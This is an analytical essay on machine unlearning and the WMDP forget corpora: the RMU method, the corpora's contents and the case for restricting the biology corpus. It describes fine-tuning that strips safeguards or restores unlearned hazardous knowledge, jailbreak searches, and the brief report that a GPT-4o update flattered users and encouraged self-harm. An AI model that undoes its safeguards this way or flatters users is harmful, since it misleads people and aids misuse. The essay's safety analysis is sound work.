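# Forget corpora for machine unlearning as dual-use resources

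## Unlearning, forget corpora and open-weight models

A forget corpus is a collection of text that researchers use to make a language model lose its knowledge of a subject. Some cover harmless subjects, such as high-school physics, but the ones that concern AI safety cover hazardous subjects, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens or computer hacking. The best known accompany the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which a consortium of academics and technical consultants published in 2024. The consortium decided to restrict access to the biology corpus. The worry behind such a restriction is that a corpus that gathers text on a dangerous subject in one place might also help someone teach that subject to a model. Whether this worry is justified is hard to say, and depends on how models learn and forget.

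### Training, fine-tuning and open weights

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text. At each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over many repetitions, the weights come to store subject knowledge as well as grammar, because that knowledge improves prediction. For example, a model that has stored some virology can more easily predict the next word of a paper on influenza. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pre-training as the key stage in which models develop their core knowledge.

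Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of text. It works much like the original training but takes far less computation, because the model already has its general abilities and needs only adjusting. Developers fine-tune a raw text predictor to turn it into a chat assistant and to make it refuse harmful requests. Other people fine-tune models for legal drafting or for a minority language.

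Who can do this depends on who holds the weights. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and users only send text and get text back. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and change them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable any filter shipped with such a model, and can fine-tune the model itself to remove safeguards or add harmful capabilities. A developer also can't undo a release, because it can't reach the copies on other people's machines. When outside testers found that OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Open-weight models are also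 capable; the *Singapore Consensus* puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability.

Fine-tuning can also break the safety training of closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents, and argues that restricting open weights therefore misses the deeper vulnerability. The argument is partly right, but a company that sells fine-tuning keeps the original weights, can inspect what customers upload, and can withdraw the service.

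That experiment also attacked refusals, which are a rather shallow safeguard. A model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the answer, and a little fine-tuning is enough to bring it out. If the model lacks the knowledge, removing its refusals gains the attacker little. Fine-tuning would then have to supply the knowledge, which requires text that contains it. This difference is the reason for trying to remove hazardous knowledge from models, and why a ready-made collection of text on the subject could be useful to an attacker.

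### Machine unlearning and its two corpora

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), the term originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model, for example because a person wanted their records deleted. The result was supposed to match a model that had never seen those examples. For large language models, training that comparison model is usually too expensive, so researchers judge forgetting by test scores instead. This is a weaker standard, because a low score shows that the model no longer produces the right answers, but not whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to reach.

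Most methods take two bodies of text. The forget corpus covers the subject to remove. The retain corpus covers what the model should keep, and it is there because the same weights serve many subjects at once, so that a change aimed at virology can easily damage chemistry or plain English. (The arrangement is usual but not universal: *SHRED* (2026) presents a method that needs no retain corpus.)

WMDP supplies both kinds of corpus and a test of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous material and cover proxy knowledge instead. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's launch post for the project, describes this as information that correlates with hazardous knowledge, is adjacent to it or is a component of it. The idea is that a model that does badly on proxy knowledge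 will probably do badly on the dangerous material too.

There is some evidence that the public biology questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. While writing the questions for *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set aside 122 as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. Models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This check covers only knowledge that fits into a multiple-choice question.

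The corpora differ from the questions, though the literature often conflates them. Each question is a sentence or two with four possible answers, written to test what a model knows. The corpora consist of long documents for training, drawn from PubMed papers for biology and from GitHub for cybersecurity. There is no chemistry corpus because Li and colleagues doubted that unlearning chemistry would be worth the damage to general ability. Yet *EvoMU* (2026), which searches automatically for new unlearning objectives, uses the biology questions as its forget set, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) calls the benchmark "the target forget set".

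The slip matters for two reasons. First, Li and colleagues designed their method to remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of text, without seeing the questions. A model trained on the test items may simply have learned to fail those items. The second reason concerns misuse. Domain experts screened the questions for sensitive information, with two additional experts checking each biology and chemistry item, and the finished set is public. Any reassurance this gives about the questions does not extend to thousands of words of research literature.

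### RMU, the method published with WMDP

The unlearning method in the WMDP paper, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations. These are the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. They carry the information the model has extracted from the text so far. RMU corrupts them when the text is about the hazardous subject and leaves them unchanged otherwise.

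It needs two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference while the other, the updated model, changes. Write $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ for the activations that each copy produces at one chosen layer for a token $t$. The forget loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

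Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget corpus $D_{\text{forget}}$, $L_f$ is its length in tokens, $u$ is a direction chosen at random once and then held fixed, and $c$ sets how far the activations are pushed. The double bars denote the distance between two vectors. Training moves the model's activations on text about the hazardous subject toward one arbitrary, meaningless point, so the later layers receive input they cannot use.

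On its own this would soon wreck the model. The retain loss holds everything else in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is zero when the updated model processes a passage $x_r$ from the retain corpus exactly as the original did, and it grows as the two drift apart. Training minimises a weighted sum,

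$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ protects general ability more strongly at the cost of less thorough forgetting. To save memory, Li and colleagues compute the loss at a single layer and change the weights of only that layer and the two before it.

RMU's random direction replaced one that had been chosen deliberately. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations away from those of an "expert" and toward those of a "novice", using the difference between the model's responses to prompts that cast it in each role. When the team tested which parts of the method mattered, they found that the direction contributed nothing. The method worked because it made activations very large on hazardous text. RMU is therefore closer to jamming a signal than to returning a model to the state of someone who never studied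 virology.

Li and colleagues tried RMU on several open-weight models. The smallest in their main results was Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy before and after unlearning biology and cybersecurity together. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, measures general knowledge, and the last four rows are individual subjects within it. Guessing would score 25% on every test.

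| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |

Random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, so only the score above 25% measures knowledge. On WMDP biology, Zephyr started 38.7 points above chance and ended 6.2 points above it, so RMU removed about five sixths of the measurable knowledge. On MMLU as a whole, it removed about 3%. The three older methods in the comparison did worse on both benchmarks. The best of them, SCRUB, reduced the biology score only to 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score to 51.2%.

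The virology row shows a worse result. The model had answered half of these ordinary exam questions correctly, but after RMU it was guessing. The likely cause is the retain corpus. Li and colleagues had assembled retain text on general biology and on computing, but found that RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because retain text too close to the forbidden subject taught it back to the model. Wikitext contains little that would help separate harmless virology from the hazardous kind, so RMU removed both.

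The team also tested whether the knowledge was still inside the model. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the right answer from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) quickly made a larger model, Yi-34B, answer a hazardous question it had refused, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after more than seven hours of searching. The jailbreak test used only one prompt from each field, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. Neither test lets the attacker change the weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models, whose providers can apply it just before deployment, and they reported that fine-tuning restores the lost knowledge.

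These figures are a baseline from 2024. WMDP has since become a standard test for unlearning hazardous knowledge. RMU, which works on the model's activations, has become one of the standard methods, along with others that work on its outputs. Researchers have not agreed on a best method. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that most methods still trade off practicality, completeness and robustness.

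### The same text with a different objective

Nothing in the forget loss is a property of the text. RMU feeds in a passage and uses it to find out where in the model the subject registers; the instruction to destroy comes entirely from the formula. Put the same passages into the ordinary training loss and the instruction becomes to learn:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right]$$

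Here $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the $i$-th token of a passage, given the tokens before it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.7 to the sum (using natural logarithms); at one in a hundred, it adds about 4.6. Making the loss small means finding weights that give the document a high probability, which is the same next-word training that gave the model its knowledge. One older family of unlearning methods directly reverses this training. Gradient ascent, the simplest of them, makes a model forget by raising the loss instead of lowering it, so its objective differs from the training objective only by a minus sign.

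A forget corpus is dual-use in this general sense, which has little to do with biology in particular. Alongside the corpora for hazardous subjects, Li and colleagues published forget corpora for economics, law and physics, which they made by splitting openly licensed textbooks into paragraphs. Those textbooks were written to teach the subjects that the corpora are used to remove.

Even so, the symmetry between unlearning and teaching is looser than the formulas suggest. RMU needs passages that are recognisably about the subject, so that they trigger the activations it is designed to disrupt, but the passages need not contain any of the facts tested. A model cannot learn from a document what the document leaves out, so a corpus could work well for forgetting and still be a poor textbook. Restoring knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed may also take much less training than teaching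 a subject from scratch, so success at restoring knowledge is weak evidence about whether a corpus can teach it to a model that never had it.

Lacking the corpus would not necessarily stop an attacker. Fine-tuning needs some text, but Casper and colleagues leave open how much of an obstacle obtaining it is. For WMDP, the answer depends partly on what its two corpora contain.

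## What the WMDP biology and cybersecurity corpora contain

Li and colleagues wrote far more about their benchmark questions than about their corpora. The seventh version of their paper describes the biology corpora in two sentences of an appendix. The description of the cybersecurity corpora is longer, but most of it is search terms and a prompt. Researchers who later worked with the corpora have supplied many of the other facts.

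### Biology

Both biology corpora consist of papers from PubMed, a free search engine for life-science literature. The forget corpus includes the papers that Li and colleagues used to write the questions. They sampled general biology papers for the retain corpus, excluding those in the forget corpus and using keywords to avoid the topics of the questions.

The forget corpus holds 24,453 papers, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering that used the corpus. That is about 19 papers for every public biology question. The question writers may have consulted that many, but it seems more likely that most of the papers were included because they cover the same topics. Li and colleagues write only that the corpus "includes" the papers used to write the questions, while *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*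 (2024) describes it as consisting of them. The difference matters because an expert must have read a paper to write a question from it, whereas nobody may have looked closely at a paper included for its topic. Outsiders can't easily check because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, the WMDP team has not published which paper led to which question.

The documents seem to be full papers, not abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on two passes through the corpus, totaling 305 million tokens, so one pass is about 152 million tokens, or roughly 6,200 per document. That is around 4,000 words, a normal length for a research article, while an abstract usually has two or three hundred. Full papers also have methods sections, where scientists explain how they did the work.

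The size of the retain corpus is less certain. O'Brien and colleagues put it at 66,360 papers, but the Center for AI Safety's own listing, *WMDP Benchmark*, gives about the same total for a dataset whose name suggests it combines several corpora.

The questions fall into six categories, and the forget corpus presumably follows them: dual-use virology, the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics (rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequences), research that makes pathogens more transmissible or virulent, viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells), and ways more people could get hold of pathogens. Some of this is also ordinary medicine. Gene therapy, for instance, depends on viral vectors.

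Work by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that much of the corpus looks like ordinary biology. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and keep those relevant to biological risk, which left 6,178 terms. The sample they print is mostly standard virology and immunology terms, including names of immune cells, laboratory enzymes and vaccines. When they tested the terms as a filter on WMDP text, it caught 98% of the documents based on the forget corpus, but 42% of everything it flagged was not based on that corpus. Bioweapons manuals would presumably have been easier to distinguish from general biology.

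Any hazardous material in the corpus is therefore probably rather dilute. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) unlearned biology with 567 paraphrases of facts from the questions instead of the papers. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found the original corpora difficult to use, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU, and used a model to turn samples of the text into questions and answers. Unlearning also needs very little of the corpus. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) unlearned biology with small subsets of the papers, and then with only the keywords from those subsets, which produced most of the effect. The rest of the corpus may still be useful for teaching a model, since the keywords contain almost none of the facts it would have to learn.

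### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity forget corpus is much smaller, with about 1,000 entries in CAIS's listing. Li and colleagues collected passages by keyword search from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documentation. They had Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, rate each passage from 0 to 10 and kept only those that scored 9 or higher.

To score well under the rating prompt, a passage had to contain instructions or code clear enough for a reader to carry out an offensive operation. A passage that discussed hacking without enough detail to act on was supposed to count as unrelated. The model therefore kept passages it rated as useful to an attacker. This is nearly the reverse of how the questions were filtered, since experts removed those they thought would help an attacker.

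The selection was probably less precise than the prompt. Mixtral had limited expertise, answering only 52% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly, and Li and colleagues mention no human check of its ratings. *SHRED*, which tests its method on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, also notes that the released text does not include every concept the questions cover.

Detailed attack instructions are also common in legitimate security work, because defenders need to know how attackers operate. Li and colleagues accept that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both. They consider biology better suited to unlearning because some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful for offence, and a model can lose it without much harm to its knowledge of medicine or general biology.

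### Chemistry and the harmless subjects

Chemistry has no corpus because Li and colleagues doubted that removing chemistry knowledge would justify the loss of general ability, though they considered the chemistry questions useful for measuring that knowledge. Unlearning biology and cybersecurity had little effect on chemistry scores. Zephyr-7B stayed at 45.8%, and the larger Yi-34B fell from 58.6% to 55.4%.

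Li and colleagues' forget corpora for economics, law and physics hold about 8,900 paragraphs in total. The team chose these subjects because they are fairly separate from the rest of MMLU and have enough exam questions for a good test. They removed most equations and exercises from the source textbooks. Unlearning physics lowered Zephyr's physics score from 38.8% to 27.0%, close to chance. Unlearning law also worked, but it lowered the jurisprudence score, which was meant to be preserved, from 71.3% to 37.0%.

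Forget corpora made of textbooks would let researchers study, at no risk, whether a model can learn a subject from a forget corpus. But the biology corpus consists of research papers, which are written for readers who already know the field, while textbooks explain a subject from the beginning. Results with textbooks might therefore overstate what a model could learn from the biology corpus.

### Hazard levels and expert screening

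Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three hazard levels. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is. Yellow is proxy knowledge, including expert-level virology in biology and reverse engineering in cybersecurity. Red is the dangerous knowledge itself, such as a recipe for smallpox or the ability to attack a power grid. They say WMDP contains only yellow knowledge.

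The levels are examples in a diagram, with no scoring rule or threshold, so it is hard to check whether a borderline item is yellow or red. The claim is at least plausible for the questions, since each one tests a single fact and the team dropped any that the expert screeners flagged as sensitive. The team applied the extra checks to biology and chemistry because those subjects raised most of the concerns. Outside lawyers also helped the team assess whether publication complied with US export controls. The team held back 122 biology questions, roughly one for every ten it published.

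Li and colleagues describe no comparable check of the corpora. In their launch post, they also argue for WMDP's safety only in terms of the questions. The legal assessment covered "the publication of WMDP", but they define WMDP as the question set, so it is unclear whether anyone assessed the corpora as well. They concede that the benchmark could become a roadmap for misuse and cite the screening of sensitive information as a safeguard, but they describe this screening only for the questions.

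Someone may have checked the corpora without recording it, but a thorough check would have taken a lot of work. If two experts each spent half an hour on every biology paper, they would need about 24,000 hours in total, or about twelve person-years of full-time work. Screening a few thousand short questions takes much less work.

The papers may not be yellow even though the questions are, because the corpus keeps each paper whole, including any details that an expert would have cut from a question. If the 122 sensitive questions were also written from PubMed papers, those papers may still be in the corpus, since Li and colleagues do not report removing them. However, any red knowledge in the corpus had already been published in journals before the papers were collected.

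### The hazard of compilation

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) proposes judging such information by how much capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available. By this test, a collection of published papers looks fairly safe, because it contains no new facts.

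Lewis and colleagues also point out that a dangerous project often needs several pieces of information, and that the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous. Information can also substitute for resources that an attacker lacks. Publicising even easily discovered information can be risky if there are many unsophisticated attackers, since some would never have found it on their own. A corpus could therefore help an attacker if finding the right papers is one of the harder steps, or if a model trained on them could stand in for an expert. It would not supply everything an attacker needs, because papers seldom convey the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires, as Lewis and colleagues note.

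Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, is more worried about compilation. His main example is the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Specialists already knew that such a virus could be made, because others had assembled far larger genomes. Most other people would not have made that connection, but news coverage explained it to them. Esvelt also complains that certain Wikipedia articles conveniently summarise hazards and cite the technical literature, and he deliberately omits references when making this point. He argues that each citation of a public hazard may seem nearly harmless, but that together they produce a "tragedy of the commons" in which dangerous details become accessible to everyone.

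Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to their questions. They wrote proxy questions because a dataset of sensitive information would itself make attackers more capable, and they cite both papers in support. (Esvelt is a coauthor of WMDP.) They don't discuss whether the reasoning also applies to their corpora.

It may apply differently, because both papers are mainly about human readers. A Wikipedia summary is useful to a person because it picks out the few things that matter. A person would get little guidance from 24,453 unranked research papers, but a developer can train a language model on all of them without identifying the important ones. A collection can be useful for training if enough of its text is relevant, even if it doesn't explain anything.

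How much work a collection would save such a person depends on its form. Suppose first that the papers are still scattered across PubMed. They make up fewer than one in a thousand of its records, which number more than 30 million according to *Top K Relevant Passage Retrieval for Biomedical Question Answering* (2023). Downloading abstracts is easy, and researchers routinely automate it. For example, a program in *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) collected up to 40 abstracts for each of many drugs.

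Knowing what to search for is harder. The researchers in that study first searched for each drug by name, then added a separate search for harms because the first might return mostly papers about benefits. With the better searches, PubMed filled in 7.4% of the facts they were looking for that Wikipedia had missed, up from 5.8%. An attacker would face the same problem with less experience, and would also have to recognise which results were useful. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which generates synthetic replacements, describes this kind of selection as the main bottleneck in building a forget corpus. It involves defining the threat, choosing subfields, finding good sources and filtering them.

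A bare list of the 24,453 PubMed identifiers would save most of that work because it would record which papers were selected. The file would contain no biology and be small enough to email. A short program could fetch the abstracts, but collecting the full papers would take some effort because they are in many places and some are behind paywalls. Many of the questions came from open-access papers, which reduces this obstacle. Esvelt's argument against linking to public hazards applies almost exactly to such a list, even though the list looks harmless.

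The assembled full text saves the remaining work of downloading the papers, converting them to plain text and cleaning them up, which is tedious but routine. *Top K Relevant Passage Retrieval for Biomedical Question Answering* describes preparing millions of PubMed records by removing tables and diagrams and splitting the text into passages. Someone who can fine-tune a model could probably download and prepare the 24,453 papers in days, and someone who couldn't would probably struggle with the fine-tuning too. Restricting the full text while publishing the identifiers would therefore achieve little.

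Li and colleagues published the search terms and rating prompt they used to select the cybersecurity corpus. Anyone could use these to build a similar corpus, though not an identical one, because GitHub changes. They have not published a comparable method for biology, so a copy of that corpus would save an attacker more work. How much more depends on how well they chose the papers, and there is little public evidence about that.

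## The decision to restrict the biology corpus

The WMDP team released nearly everything it made. In 2024 anyone could download the questions, the retain corpora, the cybersecurity forget corpus, the textbook corpora for economics, law and physics, and three models the team had treated with RMU. The exception was the biology forget corpus, which people had to request.

### Access since 2024

People who wanted the corpus seem at first to have requested it from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with staff among the paper's authors. In its undated online request form, SecureBio promises to send the dataset to the applicant, which suggests that the form predates the current download page. Applicants give their name, email address and all institutional affiliations, and list every collaborator who might see the corpus. Academic researchers also include their principal investigator, the senior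 scientist responsible for the project. By applying, all applicants agree not to share the corpus with anyone outside that list without explicit permission.

These requirements are not very strict. Someone with no affiliation can write "N/A", and the form's opening page, which contains all these questions, has no question about why the applicant wants the papers. The page also says to send an email if the dataset hasn't arrived within 24 hours, so SecureBio evidently expected to answer most requests within a day, which leaves little time for a background check beyond looking up a name on a university website.

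CAIS lists the corpus on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and gives 29 May 2025 as the date of the last update. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the WMDP team shares the corpus with users who register, and that researchers can apply for access on Hugging Face.

Registering for access can be quite different from applying for it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, found that users can often get past a gate just by agreeing to share their username and email address, though some gates ask for more. Datasets on the site can have gates too. By contrast, applicants for the speech recordings described in *PROCESS-2* (2026), which are used to study early cognitive impairment, must give their affiliation and intended research use, accept a data use agreement and wait for approval.

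O'Brien and colleagues don't specify whether requests for the biology corpus are approved automatically or reviewed by a person. Automatic approval creates a record of who took the corpus but stops nobody who is willing to leave a name, real or invented. A reviewer could at least turn some people away.

More recent papers describe the access terms inconsistently. In May 2026, *SHRED* described the forget corpus, meaning the biology and cybersecurity texts together, as "release-controlled". This may be loose wording, or the cybersecurity corpus may now also have access conditions; CAIS updated its separate listing for that corpus on the same day as the biology one. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of the side effects of methods like RMU, calls the WMDP corpus "publicly available" but links to the questions, not the corpus.

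The licence is also confusing. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), which measures the usefulness and risk of AI biology assistants under different safeguards, records an MIT licence for WMDP. An MIT licence lets anyone copy and redistribute the material, which SecureBio's form forbids. But the study used only the WMDP questions, and the licence it records presumably covers only those.

### Possible reasons for the restriction

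The seventh version of the WMDP paper, its launch post and SecureBio's form give no reason for restricting the biology corpus, so any explanation is an inference. The paper doesn't mention the restriction. In it, Li and colleagues state that the retain corpora are public, and in the introduction they promise a public release of "our datasets, code, and models" without making an exception for biology. Their launch post describes the precautions they took with the questions but doesn't discuss access to the corpora. SecureBio's form lists conditions but doesn't explain them.

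The most likely reason for the restriction is fear of misuse. The best evidence is that the team published the biology retain corpus, which differs from the restricted corpus mainly in leaving out the subjects of the questions. A biosecurity organisation handled the requests, which also seems significant.

Li and colleagues knew that training text could undo a safeguard. They point out that if a developer filters hazardous knowledge out of the training data, users may put it back by fine-tuning. They also write that in models with downloadable weights, "unlearned information can be trivially re-introduced by malicious actors". They don't connect either remark to the biology corpus, but it would be an obvious text to use for such fine-tuning.

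Copyright is another possible explanation for the restriction. Publishers hold the rights to many research papers, so distributing thousands of full texts could cause legal trouble, and the team considered licences when it chose its textbooks. But the retain corpus would raise the same problem, unless its papers have more permissive licences.

The team might also have wanted to keep the corpus out of future training data, where it could inflate benchmark scores. This seems less likely. Li and colleagues assumed that models had probably already seen many of the papers behind the questions, because they were open access. They also published the questions themselves, which would inflate scores far more if they got into the training data.

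### Why biology and not cybersecurity

If the team was worried about misuse, its decision to leave the cybersecurity forget corpus open is odd. Passage for passage, that corpus is probably more useful to an attacker than the biology corpus, because a model selected its contents for usable attack instructions. The only relearning experiment in the WMDP paper also used cybersecurity, and it showed that fine-tuning could restore what RMU had removed.

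However, the experts were more worried about biology and chemistry, and chemistry had no corpus to restrict. Li and colleagues also expected the worst outcomes in biology to be much worse than in cybersecurity. In a risk assessment at the end of their paper, they warn that the spread of bioweapons could make a catastrophic pandemic more likely, which could lead to the collapse of civilisation. Cyberattacks have a less direct path to global catastrophe. Li and colleagues treat them as a "diffuse contributor" to economic and political instability, which might in turn make a war between great powers more likely.

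Another consideration is that cybersecurity knowledge is useful for defense, which is also why Li and colleagues consider biology better suited to unlearning. They give the example of an AI system that is good at detecting anomalies in a computer network, which could help an attacker imitate normal activity but could also help a power company notice the attack.

This is a good reason to be more careful about unlearning cybersecurity, but a weaker reason to leave the corpus open. Removing knowledge from a model affects everyone who uses it, including defenders, while restricting a training corpus mostly affects unlearning researchers. A vaccine developer can still find influenza papers on PubMed, and a security analyst can still find hacking tutorials on GitHub, so restricting the corpus in either field would hinder defenders very little.

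Some of the biology also has beneficial uses. Viral vectors, for example, are used in medicine, but Li and colleagues included them because they believe wide public access to information about them would have little value and could do harm.

Attackers also have more to start with in cybersecurity than in biology. Li and colleagues note that finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it takes great skill and sometimes years of work, but that much less skilled people can use the code once someone has packaged it into a hacking toolkit. A novice can therefore get working tools without a specially trained model. Biology has no such ready-made tools, so an attacker needs more knowledge, but that knowledge gets them less far than it would in cybersecurity because they still have to do the laboratory work.

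The difference in severity seems to be the best justification for treating the two corpora differently. It suggests a policy based on the worst that could happen in each field rather than on the danger of individual documents. Such a policy is reasonable if a pandemic is a much greater danger than anything a cyberattack could cause, but it leaves open whether this collection of papers would make a pandemic more likely.

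### The argument a restriction needs

Li and colleagues don't set out an argument for restricting the corpus. A complete argument would need roughly these premises:

1. The corpus contains knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm.
2. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on the corpus gives the model that knowledge.
3. The model can then help an attacker in practice, and by more than existing open-weight models could.
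4. The attacker can't easily get equally good text elsewhere.
5. The restriction keeps the corpus from attackers at a tolerable cost to everyone else.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. For example, it doesn't matter how well a model learns from the papers if they contain nothing an attacker could use, or if the attacker could quickly assemble an equivalent collection. Most of the premises are matters of degree, though, and a restriction may be worthwhile even if some are only partly true.

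#### Harmful knowledge in the papers

There is little direct evidence about how much harmful knowledge the corpus contains. *SHRED* reports a rough test of whether the forget corpora cover the benchmark. For each question, it checks whether any word of at least seven letters in the correct answer appears in the corpus. At least one did for 92.9% of the biology questions, compared with 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

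The high biology figure comes from a very lenient test. One matching word is enough, even if the passage is about something else, and many of the matches were coincidences. The biology corpus is also so large that it probably contains most of the field's common technical terms. *SHRED* concludes that a substantial fraction of the WMDP questions depend on knowledge outside the corpora.

O'Brien and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, 1,000 abstracts from the biology corpus and had it write multiple-choice questions about biological threats. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory, but that other people would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. If the model followed these instructions, even the abstracts contain a good deal of specialist knowledge. The full papers must contain more.

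Specialist knowledge isn't necessarily dangerous, however. Li and colleagues chose topics that they thought were unlikely to add significant risk in a public benchmark. They say the questions about making and acquiring pathogens mainly cover what a low-skilled person can readily find online. If the same is true of the papers in the corpus, restricting them would achieve little, but the papers may well go into more practical detail.

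#### Fine-tuning and its alternatives

An attacker with the corpus wouldn't have to train a model on it, because a model can also use a document included in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models whose training data they had filtered to remove hazardous biology. Those models did well on the test questions when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

This kind of help may not be very useful. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can give a model a search tool could probably use the tool directly. Fine-tuning could be more useful if it let the model draw on thousands of papers at once, because the attacker wouldn't have to know which ones mattered. The argument for a restriction therefore depends on whether models can learn new subjects through fine-tuning, and not only on whether they can recover knowledge that unlearning has suppressed.

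#### Practical help beyond existing models

Even a model that learned the facts might not be much help in making a weapon. Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high WMDP score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the necessary sequence of steps. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* calls the biology questions a "knowledge proxy, not practical actionability".

Li and colleagues respond to the common objection that knowledge isn't the main obstacle because attackers also need materials and equipment. They argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce those obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. Knowing about a more dangerous pathogen also increases the expected damage, even if the chance of success stays the same. These are good reasons to take knowledge seriously, but they don't show that fine-tuning on this corpus would give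 attackers much that they lack.

The biology corpus probably wouldn't add much to an ordinary open-weight model, which may have seen many of the papers during pre-training. The gain should be larger for a model whose developer filtered them out. O'Brien and colleagues cite several leading developers that have said publicly that they filter harmful content from their training data, though none has given precise details. If filtering becomes common, open access to the corpus could make the filtering easier to undo.

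An attacker can choose which model to start from. As long as someone offers a capable open-weight model with unfiltered knowledge of biology, they have little reason to try to restore that knowledge to a filtered one. Restricting the corpus would matter most if nearly all of the best open-weight models lacked this knowledge, which would require a lot of cooperation between developers.

#### Other sources of text

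The papers were all public before the team collected them, so restricting the corpus withholds only the team's selection. The more confident one is that published papers contain dangerous knowledge, the harder it is to believe that restricting one collection of them will keep that knowledge from attackers.

Researchers already use substitutes for the official biology corpus in unlearning. Zhu and colleagues compare the official corpus with several of these, including documents that another team selected from a large public dataset using the single keyword "Biology", and 20,000 passages that GPT-4o-mini wrote about biosecurity. Such collections are easy to make, but general biology material might not contain the facts an attacker would want a model to learn.

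#### What the gate costs and prevents

The gate has not stopped research. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026), a study of unlearning in teams of AI agents that share a model, used 900 documents from the official biology corpus. CAIS's listing shows 565 downloads of that corpus and 192 of the cybersecurity one, so a fair number of people are evidently getting access. The figures are crude because one person can download a dataset repeatedly and Hugging Face's counters normally cover only the past month. They also don't count people who saw the gate and gave up.

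It is harder to tell how many attackers the gate stops. The gate might deter someone who is impulsive or afraid of leaving a record, but a determined person could give a false name or pose as a student. The promise not to redistribute the corpus also depends on every recipient's honesty. If one of them posts a copy, neither SecureBio nor CAIS can recall it.

A gate that stops few attackers can still be worthwhile if the harm is large enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the restriction prevents an attack, $H$ the harm that the attack would have caused, and $C$ the cost to legitimate users. In simple expected-value terms, the restriction is worthwhile if

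$$pH > C$$

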